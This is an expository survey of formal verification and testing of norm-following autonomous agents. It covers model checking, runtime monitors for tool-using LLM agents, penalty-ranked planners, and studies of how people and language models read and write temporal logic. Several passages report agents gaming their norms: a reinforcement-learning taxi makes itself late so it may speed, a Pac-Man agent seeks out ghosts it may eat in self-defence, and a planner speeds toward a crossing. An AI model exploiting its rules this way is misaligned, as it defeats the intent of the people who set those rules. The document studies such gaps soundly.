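Ranks can also change with the situation, since moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when an aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. Ethan has a separate ranking for each phase of flight, and its designers assumed that they knew every phase and that the aircraft is always in exactly one. If two phases overlapped, the rankings might not determine which of two rules is worse to break. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, proposes a reasoning cycle that uses logical descriptions of the agent's context.

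### A robot that should keep people out of a hole

Model checkers can also calculate how likely an outcome is if the designer supplies a probability for each uncertain event. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, did this for a robot and two people on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can step in the way, but it also has its own destination.

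The program's consequence engine simulates each action the robot could take next. It keeps the actions whose outcomes are least harmful to people, then narrows those to the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its destination.

Dennis and colleagues first checked this engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision or the robot in a collision. This makes 16⁴, or 65,536, cases. They used AJPF to verify that the engine selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if every other action would too. They also verified similar properties for the other outcomes, which confirmed that the engine follows the intended order of priorities.

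On the grid, AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its destination. It could not verify that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger. The researchers therefore proved a conditional property for each person h:

□(B(danger(h)) ∧ B(path_to(h)) → □¬B(in_hole(h)))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes". If the robot ever believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that they have fallen in.

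Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected this to be true for both people, because a robot that could reach either of them might have to let one fall. In this model the robot never faces that choice, because whenever both people are in danger, the hole is between it and the second person. The robot then has no safe path to that person, so the formula's condition is false.

Prism then calculated that the first person never falls into the hole and that the second falls with probability 0.71875. The second person falls because of the robot's first move. The robot cannot detect that the people are in danger until they have moved, so it starts by heading for its destination. It always goes to the same far corner, which puts the hole between it and the second person. Every choice follows the priorities correctly, but the engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot take into account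 that the first move will make a rescue impossible.

The figure describes the model and depends on its assumptions. In earlier experiments with small physical robots, some of which played the people, the rescuer saved at least one "human" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the model, at least one person is always safe, and both are safe in about 28% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude grid, on which the robot can reach any square in one step. The people also move differently in the model than in the experiments, and checking the program could not have shown that the 50% chance was a poor description of how they walk.

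### Proofs about GOAL programs and norms

A designer can also prove a property from the rules of a logic, without exploring a state graph. Jensen does this in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* for an agent that has to fetch a red block from a room and bring it to a drop zone. Jensen first translates each action into a Hoare triple, a statement of the form {before} action {after}. For instance, if the agent believes it is in the drop zone and goes to room 1, it then believes it is in room 1.

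The proof then links conditions with the operator "ensures". The formula "φ ensures ψ" means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and that ψ does become true. To establish it, Jensen shows two things:

- For every action a: {φ ∧ ¬ψ} a {φ ∨ ψ}.
- For at least one action a′: {φ ∧ ¬ψ} a′ {ψ}.

In words, no action can make φ false without making ψ true, and some action makes ψ true. GOAL allows only fair runs, so the agent cannot put that action off forever. A chain of such steps leads from the initial state to one in which the agent believes it has collected the block.

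The proof assumes that only this agent acts, that every action has exactly one outcome, that actions take no time, and that the agent knows everything about the environment at the start. In the original task, an agent discovers where the blocks are by entering the rooms, so Jensen had to write their positions into its initial beliefs. The program also lists no effects for going to a room, because GOAL agents normally learn the results of their actions by perception. The Hoare triple supplies these effects by assuming that the agent will perceive what the designer expects, so the theorem no longer applies if somebody locks the door.

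In separate work, Jensen formalised GOAL and its logic in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Isabelle accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions and rules, so it catches mistakes that a human reader might miss. The formalisation did not cover the translation from program code into logic, which Jensen had not yet fully automated. If the translation contained an error, the proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a different agent from the one in the code.

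Isabelle can also test norms before anyone builds an agent around them. In LogiKEy, a method that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre published in 2020, the designer defines a deontic logic inside Isabelle's logic and writes the norms in it. Automatic provers then search for contradictions or unwanted consequences, while another tool searches for a situation in which all the norms hold. If the designer writes Chisholm's four sentences in standard deontic logic, the provers can derive the contradiction about whether Jones ought to tell his neighbours. The designer can replace the logic and rerun the tests on the same norms. Like the AOPL checks, these tests can pass norms that are consistent but still the wrong ones.

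Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build a model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions, and model-check it with temporal logic queries.

### Checking an agent while it runs

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concludes that fully formal verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, because some of their components are not symbolic and their state graphs become too large. Run-time checking avoids both problems by examining only the current run. A separate program, called a monitor, reads each event and checks the events so far against a formula.

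For the agent that might buy the same book twice, the formula could be "always, if the agent pays, it has not paid before". The monitor needs no model of the shop or the website. If it only reads the record, it reports the second payment after the money has gone, but it can block that payment if the agent has to send each action through it first. A BDI agent, however, may treat a blocked action like any other failed step and try another plan, so somebody still has to check what the agent does after the monitor intervenes.

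A monitor can never report a violation of "eventually the agent is at home", because the agent might still arrive later. If the property has a deadline, such as midnight, the monitor can report a violation when the agent misses it. A day without violations shows only that nothing went wrong that day.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a "dry run" that lets an inspector question a rover in a nuclear waste store before it acts. The inspector asks why the rover can't go to a point too close to a storage drum. The agent evaluates the instruction without carrying it out, and the system explains which rule prevents it. Like a test, a dry run covers only the instructions that the inspector thinks of.

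A monitor's results also depend on what the record contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sets out five general obligations for agents that use a language model to choose software tools. Each requires approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. When run on existing records, the monitor reported violations in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%) from the benchmark AgentDojo. None of the benchmark's 6,899 runs contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later opportunity to approve anything. The rule requiring approval before payment therefore prohibited all payments in practice. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules require agents to ask before they change anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before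 the change. The paper also tests a narrower payment rule, under which a payment is a violation only if the payee does not appear in account data that the agent has already retrieved. On AgentDojo's harmless banking runs, this reduced false alarms about payments from 11 in 25 to 6 in 25.

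## What happened when planners followed the written rules

Model checkers and monitors check an agent's behaviour against properties that somebody has already written down. A planning experiment can also reveal problems that nobody wrote a property for, because the solver returns a complete plan that a person can read. Tummala and Inclezan ran such experiments on agents that plan under a policy with penalties. Some plans followed the agent's instructions exactly but were still not what a sensible designer would want.

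### Two test domains

The Rooms domain is a building with nine rooms. The agent must get from one room to another through doors, some of them locked or one-way. It can unlock a door with its own key or with a badge that opens any door. Some rooms may be on fire or contaminated, and the agent may have protective equipment. The policy requires the agent to use a key before the badge if it has both, allows it to use the badge at most three times, and forbids it to open a one-way door from the wrong side. The policy also normally forbids entering a burning or contaminated room, but an agent with protective equipment may enter a burning one.

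The Traffic Norms domain is the 14-location city from the earlier example, where a car chose between a short route and a long one. Its 11 policy statements cover speed limits, signs, traffic lights, school buses and pedestrians. The car has to choose a speed for every road as well as a route.

Tummala and Inclezan compared their agent with Harders and Inclezan's 2023 agent on 14 Rooms scenarios and 13 Traffic scenarios. The new agent's non-emergency mode, which ranks penalties above time, corresponds to the older agent's Normal mode, which looks for the shortest plan without forbidden actions. The new emergency mode, which ranks time above penalties, corresponds to Risky mode, which looks for the shortest plan regardless of the policy.

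### How long planning took

Each figure below is a range of averages over ten runs, with both frameworks on the same computer:

| Domain | Scenarios | New framework | Older framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 1–14 | 0.15–0.42 s | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic, six speeds | 1–10 | 3.6–5.5 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic, eleven speeds | 11–13 | 12.6–18.6 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

In Rooms, the corresponding modes found plans of the same length in every scenario. Tummala and Inclezan think the new framework is faster there because it uses simpler measurements, whereas the older one calculates figures such as the percentage of actions that the policy explicitly permits. Scenario 10 fits this explanation, since the older framework took about three seconds to find the best plan even though that plan contains no actions.

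In Traffic, the new framework is slower because it has to find good speeds. A route of four roads allows 1,296 combinations of speeds if each road has six options, 4,096 if each has eight and 14,641 if each has eleven. The older framework does much less work because changing the speeds on a route doesn't change the plan's length.

To measure this effect, Tummala and Inclezan reran the first ten traffic scenarios with seven and eight speeds. The average time in non-emergency mode rose from 4.2 seconds with six speeds to 5.1 with seven and 9.0 with eight. In emergency mode it rose from 4.3 to 5.5 and then 9.8. The averages rose slightly more in emergency mode, although Tummala and Inclezan describe non-emergency mode as more sensitive. The time for Scenario 5, where the destination is close, hardly changed in non-emergency mode.

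They then made the solver skip any policy rule about an action that the agent cannot physically perform at that moment. The longest traffic runtime fell from 18.6 seconds to 6.0. The paper presents this change as a way to save time, but it also prevents an error that the rules as printed would cause. The pedestrian rule requires the car to stop at a location if people are crossing there, regardless of where the car is. A car at location 6 would therefore receive a penalty for not stopping at location 5 when people are crossing there. The faster version skips the rule in this case because a car at location 6 cannot stop at location 5.

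### Shortest plans, slow cars and a needless detour

Tummala and Inclezan criticise the older framework's plans. In one of their examples, a car has to get from location 6 to location 1, and the Risky mode treats three plans as equally good because each takes four roads. In the first plan, the car drives past pedestrians crossing the street and possibly through a red light. In the second, it enters a road marked "Do not enter" and later drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. The third follows the same route as the second but keeps to the 45 mph limit.

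Risky mode prefers a plan without a stop when stopping would add a step. Its plans were shorter than the new emergency plans in six of the 13 traffic scenarios. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the difference to the new agent's stops for pedestrians and school buses.

The older Normal mode excludes forbidden actions, but some of its plans had the car driving at 5 mph on roads with a 25 mph limit. No rule forbids slow driving, and driving along a road counts as one action at any speed, so the ranking did not favour going faster. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala had described the same problem in an earlier paper on the framework, *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. They warned that such a car would cause traffic jams and might provoke unsafe driving by others, and suggested adding travel time to the ranking.

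In one of Inclezan and colleagues' tests in the Rooms domain, an agent in a cautious mode took ten steps to reach its destination, while agents in two less cautious modes took four. The cautious agent took the longer path only to unlock a door. The policy explicitly permits unlocking, and the cautious mode ranks the percentage of explicitly permitted actions above plan length, so the agent preferred the detour. The researchers compare this to an agent looking for a reward for good behaviour. They would keep the mode anyway, since some people may treat rules the same way.

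The new framework does include travel time, and Tummala and Inclezan say that its non-emergency agent therefore keeps close to the speed limit, but the time values in their paper don't guarantee this. Driving along a road takes 15 units at any speed up to 35 mph, 10 units at speeds from 36 to 55 mph, and 5 units at higher speeds. On a 25 mph road, driving at 5 mph therefore takes as long as driving at 25 mph. Neither speed carries a penalty, so the two plans tie and the solver may return either. The non-emergency plan that they print does use 25 mph on such a road, but only by chance, unless their code has finer time values than the paper. The paper doesn't discuss the tie. A designer could remove it by calculating each driving time from the road's length and the car's speed.

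### Eighty-five miles per hour to a pedestrian crossing

In Scenario 5, the car has to get from location 6 to location 4 through location 5, where pedestrians will be crossing at step 1. Both agents are in their least law-abiding mode.

| Step | Older Risky mode | New emergency mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive to location 5 at 65 mph (limit 25) | Drive to location 5 at 85 mph (limit 25) |
| 1 | Drive on to location 4 at 15 mph (limit 15) | Stop at location 5 |
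| 2 | | Drive on to location 4 at 45 mph (limit 15) |

Tummala and Inclezan use this example to show two improvements. The new agent stops for the pedestrians and chooses its speeds to save time. It arrives sooner despite stopping, because by their time values its plan takes 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 units and the older plan takes 5 + 15 = 20.

The paper does not comment on how fast the new car approaches the crossing. The car drives at 60 mph over the limit towards a place where, according to its own plan, people will be in the road. This is partly because emergency mode ranks time first, so the agent accepts a 3-point penalty on the first road to cover it in 5 time units instead of 15.

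But the ranking gives the agent no reason to choose 85 mph over 65. Both speeds take 5 units, and both receive a 3-point penalty because the penalty for speeding stops rising once the car is 20 mph over the limit. Tummala and Inclezan write that a higher speed brings a higher penalty, which is true only below that threshold. The solver could just as well have returned the slower plan.

It is unclear why the car drives at only 45 mph on the second road, or why it drives at the slower speeds on the short route in the earlier example, since driving faster would save time for the same penalty. In both plans, the car drives at 45 mph on every road with a 15 mph limit and at 85 mph on the rest, so the model may contain a speed cap that the paper doesn't mention.

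The model also leaves out braking distance. A car that drives at 85 mph in one step can be stationary in the next, so in the model its speed doesn't add to the danger for people at the crossing. An engineer reading the plan would notice the danger at once, but the solver has no information about it.

### What the ban on harm still permits

The car in Scenario 5 stops because Tummala and Inclezan added a constraint against harming people. The constraint excludes every plan that breaks a rule marked with a very high penalty, and they marked the rules about pedestrians and school buses this way. In the tests, the constraint worked as intended, and the agent stopped where the older one had driven on.

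The constraint covers only the marked rules. Running a red light still carries a 3-point penalty, as does entering a "Do not enter" road, so an emergency agent will do either to save a single unit of time. The pedestrian rule applies while pedestrians are crossing at the car's location, so it doesn't cover the approach to the crossing. These gaps follow from the rules as printed and are not among the paper's own criticisms. A designer could close the last gap by adding a marked rule that limits speed on any road leading to an occupied crossing.

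The printed program has another gap, because its solver adds penalty points for a violation only if the policy states a penalty for that rule. If the designer forgets to state one, the agent can break the rule without penalty, even in non-emergency mode. The older Normal mode would still have excluded the action, since it rules out everything the policy forbids. In an early outline of the project, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, Tummala (2023) asked whether actions that nobody had encoded should carry a default penalty. A default penalty for every prohibition would prevent this mistake.

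### A taxi that waited until it was late

An agent that learns its behaviour can find similar gaps. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combined reinforcement learning with explicit norms in a system called π-NoCCHIO.

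The system contains a model of each stakeholder, such as a taxi company and the police, with that stakeholder's arguments about when a norm applies. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road, and a taxi stops there. The company's model contains the argument that taxis are an exception, and the police's model contains the counterargument that the exception doesn't hold if there is a parking space nearby. A component called the judge decides which arguments to accept. If the norm still applies, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

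Alcaraz keeps this signal separate from the reward because, if the agent added the two together, a large enough reward could outweigh any violation. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future violations and one of future reward. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Tummala and Inclezan's non-emergency mode has the same order of priorities, with travel time in place of reward.

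Alcaraz tested the system on a grid of 100 squares, where a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a building. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. There were four versions of the task:

| Version | What is different | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Every step costs time | Reward of 77, where 79 is the most possible without a violation |
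| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger | The best possible reward, 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | A person may reinstate the speeding ban when an exception applies | The taxi obeys the reinstated ban |
| Taxi-D | A small stretch of pavement offers a short cut | The standard taxi doesn't take it; a variant that tolerates one violation does |

The taxi fell two points short in Taxi-A because it took a step back before picking up its passenger. It did this because it could not tell when "morning" was about to become "day", which changes whether it may stop on the road.

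The perfect score of zero violations in Taxi-B is more troubling, because the taxi made itself late so that it could speed. The company's model allows speeding when the taxi is late, and counts a taxi with a passenger in the evening as late. The trained taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, and driving fast afterwards halved the penalty for each step.

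Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and treats it as a general problem for norm-guided learning. Another example, from Neufeld and colleagues, is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent must not eat ghosts but may eat an adjacent orange one in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts.

Alcaraz proposes several remedies that change the ranking. The simplest adds a third estimate, ranked between violations and reward. It estimates whether the agent will act against a norm by using an exception it created itself. With this ranking, the taxi could still wait until evening but should then drive slowly. But an agent can also create an exception for a good reason. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs so that they would be allowed outside, while others just wanted a dog. Another remedy lets the agent use an exception that arose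 while it was pursuing a different goal. The designer has to specify which states count as goals, so the result again depends on a hand-written specification.

### How far a few scenarios go

A single scenario is enough to prove that a ranking allows a bad plan, such as driving at 85 mph towards a crossing in emergency mode or having a taxi exploit its own lateness. The experiments don't show how often such plans would occur on real roads, because the researchers designed the maps, rules and scenarios themselves, and the 13 traffic scenarios were all set in one small city.

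The test agents also know far more than a real agent would. Inclezan and colleagues assume that every action has exactly one outcome and that the agent knows the complete initial state. In Scenario 5, the car plans to stop one step before the pedestrians cross. A real car that learned about the pedestrians only on arrival could not safely follow the published plan.

The runtimes are just as hard to generalise. In the tests by Inclezan and colleagues, the hardest traffic scenario took about 30 seconds on average in cautious mode. In the later comparison, run on a different computer, the older framework never took more than 2 seconds for a traffic scenario. The encoding, the machine and the number of speeds can all affect these figures. Comparisons within one set of tests, such as the doubling of the average time between six speeds and eight, are safer to rely on.

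Some modes were barely tested. Inclezan and colleagues found no plan in any of their 11 traffic scenarios for a paranoid agent, which accepts only explicitly permitted actions, because traffic rules mostly list what drivers may not do. They expect this mode to be more useful in places with high security. They also say that their pragmatic mode, which puts short plans first but excludes forbidden actions, seemed closest to how people generally behave, though they did not compare its plans with people's actual choices.

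One result in the later comparison has no obvious explanation. In Scenario 13, the older Normal mode returned a nine-step plan, and the new non-emergency mode returned a six-step plan. The nine-step plan breaks no rules, so its penalty should be 0. The new agent minimizes penalties first, so its six-step plan should also have a penalty of 0. But Normal mode looks for the shortest plan that breaks no rules, so it should have found the six-step plan too. The two programs may differ in a way the paper does not describe, such as the maximum plan length.

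A small domain can also hide a mistake in the ranking. Glaze and Inclezan describe their Normal mode as preferring short plans, then plans with more explicitly permitted actions. But the program they print ranks actions that the policy doesn't cover second and explicitly permitted actions third. Between two equally short plans, this agent would choose the one with fewer explicitly permitted actions. The mistake couldn't show up in their mining robot example because the robot's policy contains only obligations. No action is explicitly permitted, so every plan gets the same score on both measures.

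## How well people and language models read and write specifications

A reader could find the mistake in the ranking by comparing Glaze and Inclezan's printed program with their description of it, without running the robot. Researchers often say that an advantage of logic is that people can read the rules and judge whether they are right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 for evidence of this and found 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to humans. None of these papers included a test on people other than their own authors.

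### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. The setting was a game on a grid in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which do not move. Each question showed a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical measurements to linear temporal logic (LTL). Participants chose one of three answers:

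- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still lets blue lose.

In an invented example, blue starts at home and the specification is "within 20 steps blue is at the flag, and within 30 steps blue is at home". A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there satisfies this specification, even though it looks like a description of winning, because blue is at home at step 0 and the second half is therefore already true. The third answer is correct. If the flag were ten squares away and the first limit were two steps, the second answer would be correct.

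Participants saw the specifications in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line, and indented nested parts. The third was a decision tree. Each person answered 30 questions drawn from a set of 60 and was paid more for more correct answers.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

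Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. For a designer, this error is worse than rejecting a valid specification, because it means approving rules that permit failure.

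Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied a lot among the 13 who knew them well.

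Many participants preferred the English version, but format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. Length had no significant effect either, though all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols).

Siu and colleagues do not treat 45% as an estimate of how well people would check a real robot. Their participants were new to the task, whereas an operator would know the system and have more to lose from a mistake. Experts in formal methods also rarely check specifications by hand, so they may lack practice at it. The result still counts against the assumption that people can validate rules because the rules have a precise meaning.

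### Writing a formula from an English sentence

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied smaller tasks with people who had all learned some LTL. They asked participants to translate formulas into English, to translate English into formulas, and to judge whether a given run satisfies a formula. The study had four rounds:

| Round | Participants | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
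|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | Used to develop the questions | Used to develop the questions |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

In every round with error rates, participants made more errors writing formulas than reading them. Students and researchers are harder to compare, because Greenman and colleagues clarified some questions after round 2, in which 18 answers had been correct under a different but reasonable reading of the English, and because each researcher answered only two of the five writing questions.

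The most common writing error was a missing "always", which occurred in 47 of the 285 answers in round 2. One question required a formula meaning that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later. The correct formula is G(Red → F Blue), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Without the G, the formula requires the blue light to come on only if the red light is on at the first instant. The shorter formula is therefore true if the red light is off at the start and comes on a second later, even if the blue light never comes on.

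The same mistake would invalidate the check that the agent never cycles in the rain on its way home. Without the "always", the formula is true of every run that starts with the agent standing still, so a model checker would report that the program satisfies it even though Plan B can lead the agent to cycle in the rain.

A subtler error came from a question about a red light that is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. Several people wrote

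F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red),

where X means "in the next state". They seem to have read "eventually" as picking out the first time the light comes on. But F can pick any state. If the light comes on, goes off, comes on again and then stays off, the formula is true because of the second time. A correct version is

¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red),

which keeps the light off until the one state in which it is on. Twelve students in round 2 and three in round 4 made this error, and so did some of the researchers. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If the designer of the book-buying agent used the faulty pattern for "the agent pays exactly once", the run with two payments would pass.

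Some errors came from the notation. In round 2, students used a language that writes X as "after". A few wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English. The tool inserted an "and" between neighbouring terms without warning, so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for later students, and the maintainers of the modelling language Alloy agreed to allow the implicit "and" only at line breaks.

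Even specialists can misjudge a short formula. Greenman and colleagues also list G(Red) U ¬Red as a mistake, presumably for a light that stays on and then goes off. They describe the formula as impossible to satisfy, but by the definition of "until" in their appendix, it is true whenever the red light is off at the first instant, because then there is no earlier instant at which G(Red) has to hold.

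Participants in this study had no solver to test their answers with. A solver would have exposed some of their mistakes but not all, because a checker finds no counterexample when the program and the formula are wrong in the same way.

Differences in both training and task may help explain why reading errors were 15–24% here, compared with the 55% in the capture-the-flag experiment. Paraphrasing a formula requires knowing what it means, while validating it also requires working out everything it allows. For example, a person can correctly paraphrase "within 30 steps blue is at home" without noticing that blue is already at home.

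Both studies tested temporal logic. Siu and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on Z, a language for specifying software, in which trained computer scientists sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning habits, especially when a specification referred to familiar things. These error rates may not carry over to obligations or agent programs, which have their own difficulties, such as working out which of two defaults a "prefer" statement favours or what an agent does after a plan fails. Researchers could run a comparable experiment by showing people the four-line military policy and asking whether a captain may command a mission that somebody else authorised.

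### Explaining a nurse's schedule

A program could explain particular decisions to people who have trouble seeing what rules imply. In July 2026 Merhout and Inclezan published such a system for an agent that draws up nurses' schedules under a policy in AOPL, the authorisation and obligation language. Two of the policy's 20 rules are general: the agent may not understaff a shift, and it should normally make each nurse's two weekly days off consecutive. The other 18 record what individual nurses prefer. For most rules, a violation adds 3 penalty points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7.

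The system answers a "why" question by working out what would happen otherwise. Suppose a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off. The system adds a constraint that forbids giving her that day off and runs the solver again. The new schedule has a 3-point penalty for a rule about Zelda's days off. The system looks up the English sentence stored with that rule and replies that, without this day off, all possible schedules would violate policies, including "The agent must schedule Zelda's first day off on a Saturday."

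In the second example, the question is why Howard, who has no stated preferences, is not on the day shift on 8 February. Forcing him onto it puts another nurse, Yanni, on the night shift, although she prefers days. Here the search was too large to finish, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. The explanation still says that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which an unfinished search cannot establish. A note adds that other schedules might violate different policies.

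Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. For each explanation, nine people (75%) said it made sense at first reading. Most of the others had to reread it, and one person said the explanation about Zelda did not make sense. Three people wanted more information about Zelda's case, and five wanted more about Howard's.

These answers show that most participants found the explanations clear. The survey included no wrong rules, so it did not test whether participants could find one. If Zelda had asked for Sundays and somebody had entered Saturday, the explanation would be the same as it is now. It would describe the program accurately, and only someone who knew what Zelda had asked for could notice the mistake.

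The programmer writes the stored sentence separately from the rule, so the sentence can also hide an error in the rule. Suppose the night shift needs three nurses but the programmer typed a minimum of one. The sentence "the agent may not understaff any shift" would still look right because it doesn't include the number.

Missing rules are even harder to notice, because an explanation lists only the rules that the alternative schedule would break. In the published schedule, Howard works the night shift on 2 February and the early morning shift on 3 February. The paper does not give the shift hours, but in most hospitals this would leave him little or no rest. None of the rules that Merhout and Inclezan describe forbids this sequence, and neither of the two survey questions is about it.

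Experiments can test how well people understand an agent by measuring whether they find its faults, rather than asking whether they feel they understand it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) did this for agents that learn by trial and error. Users choose conditions from drop-down menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car" and "ends in lane 4". The system turns these into a temporal logic formula, searches a library of recorded runs and plays the clips that match. In one study, people without special training could understand and write such queries. In another, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in an agent's behaviour with the query system than with a fixed selection of clips. Users still had to think of what to ask, and the agents had no written rules to inspect.

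### Translation by language models

Designers can also avoid writing formulas by giving a language model an English sentence to translate. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) argues that high scores on this task can mislead because most tests leave out one of the steps. One sentence in the paper's benchmark requires a warehouse robot to be doing at least one of three things at every moment: waiting, taking "the long chair" to the loading dock, or looking for "the glass for alcoholic beverage".

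A translator first has to find the three phrases that describe actions and replace them with placeholders. It then translates "at every moment, at least one of 1, 2 or 3 holds" into G(1 ∨ 2 ∨ 3). Finally, it has to connect each placeholder to a name the robot's software uses. The "long chair" is the object called "bench", and the "glass for alcoholic beverage" is "wine_glass".

In the middle step, the best system translated 100% of the sentences correctly in all three of the benchmark's settings when it was given ready-made placeholders. Connecting phrases to names was much harder. In the warehouse, the best method got every name right in only 13% of sentences. For the whole process, English and colleagues report scores of 46% in the warehouse, 54% in a search-and-rescue setting and 60% for traffic lights.

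Those last figures may be too high. A warehouse sentence should not be translated correctly 46% of the time if all its names are right only 13% of the time. The whole-process figures are almost identical to those from another test in the paper, which checks only that a formula is true of one good run and false of one bad run. A wrong formula can pass that test. For example, if "wine_glass" became "cup" in the formula above, a good run in which the robot only waits and delivers the bench would not reveal the error.

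The models that did the naming were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

The reference answers involve choices about interpretation. One search-and-rescue sentence begins "If deliver aid to the safe rescuer holds and request assistance holds next". Its reference formula begins with "always", although the sentence doesn't contain "always" or "whenever". A literal translation would be marked wrong, yet Greenman and colleagues count adding an unstated "always" as an error when people translate in the other direction.

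### What a correctness guarantee covers

Some recent systems come with a mathematical guarantee about how often the translation is right. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds each formula one symbol at a time. At every step, it asks a language model for the next symbol ten times and uses the frequency of each answer as a measure of confidence. It keeps every answer above a threshold. If more than one is left, it asks a second model the same question and keeps only the answers that both models support. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

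The threshold comes from a calibration set of tasks with known correct formulas. The system finds how low the confidence in a correct symbol can fall on those tasks, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of new tasks, such as 95%, should keep the correct symbol at every step. In tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on tasks for a delivery robot, the results were:

| Target | Correct formulas | Formulas that needed the user's help | The same without a second model |
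|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

The guarantee concerns the average over repeated draws of tasks, so the small shortfalls do not contradict it. It holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and the user picks the correct symbol whenever the system offers it. A warehouse that calibrates the system on delivery orders and then uses it for emergency instructions has no guarantee, although Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the system also performed well on unfamiliar kinds of task.

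"Correct" here means equivalent to the formula in the dataset. One task tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. The dataset's formula lets the robot deliver the pass before reaching street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues also give a second reading, in which the robot must deliver the pass afterwards. They chose the first because it matched what they had meant, so the second counts as an error. They point out that the guarantee may no longer hold for a user who interprets the instructions differently.

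A reference formula can also be wrong. The paper gives G ¬crate_8 as the translation of "Never pick up crate 8". Under its naming rules, "crate_8" means the robot is near the crate and "p_crate_8" means the robot picks it up, so the printed formula forbids the robot to go near the crate. This may be only an error in the text. But if the calibration set contained such a formula, the system would count the wrong translation as a success, and the guarantee would cover it.

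*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the translator unchanged and adds a program that accepts or withholds each finished formula. The program translates the formula back into English and has a language model compare the result with the original instruction. It also translates the instruction several times and measures how often the formulas agree. It combines both results into one score and accepts the formula if the score is good enough.

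The guarantee is that

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ α,

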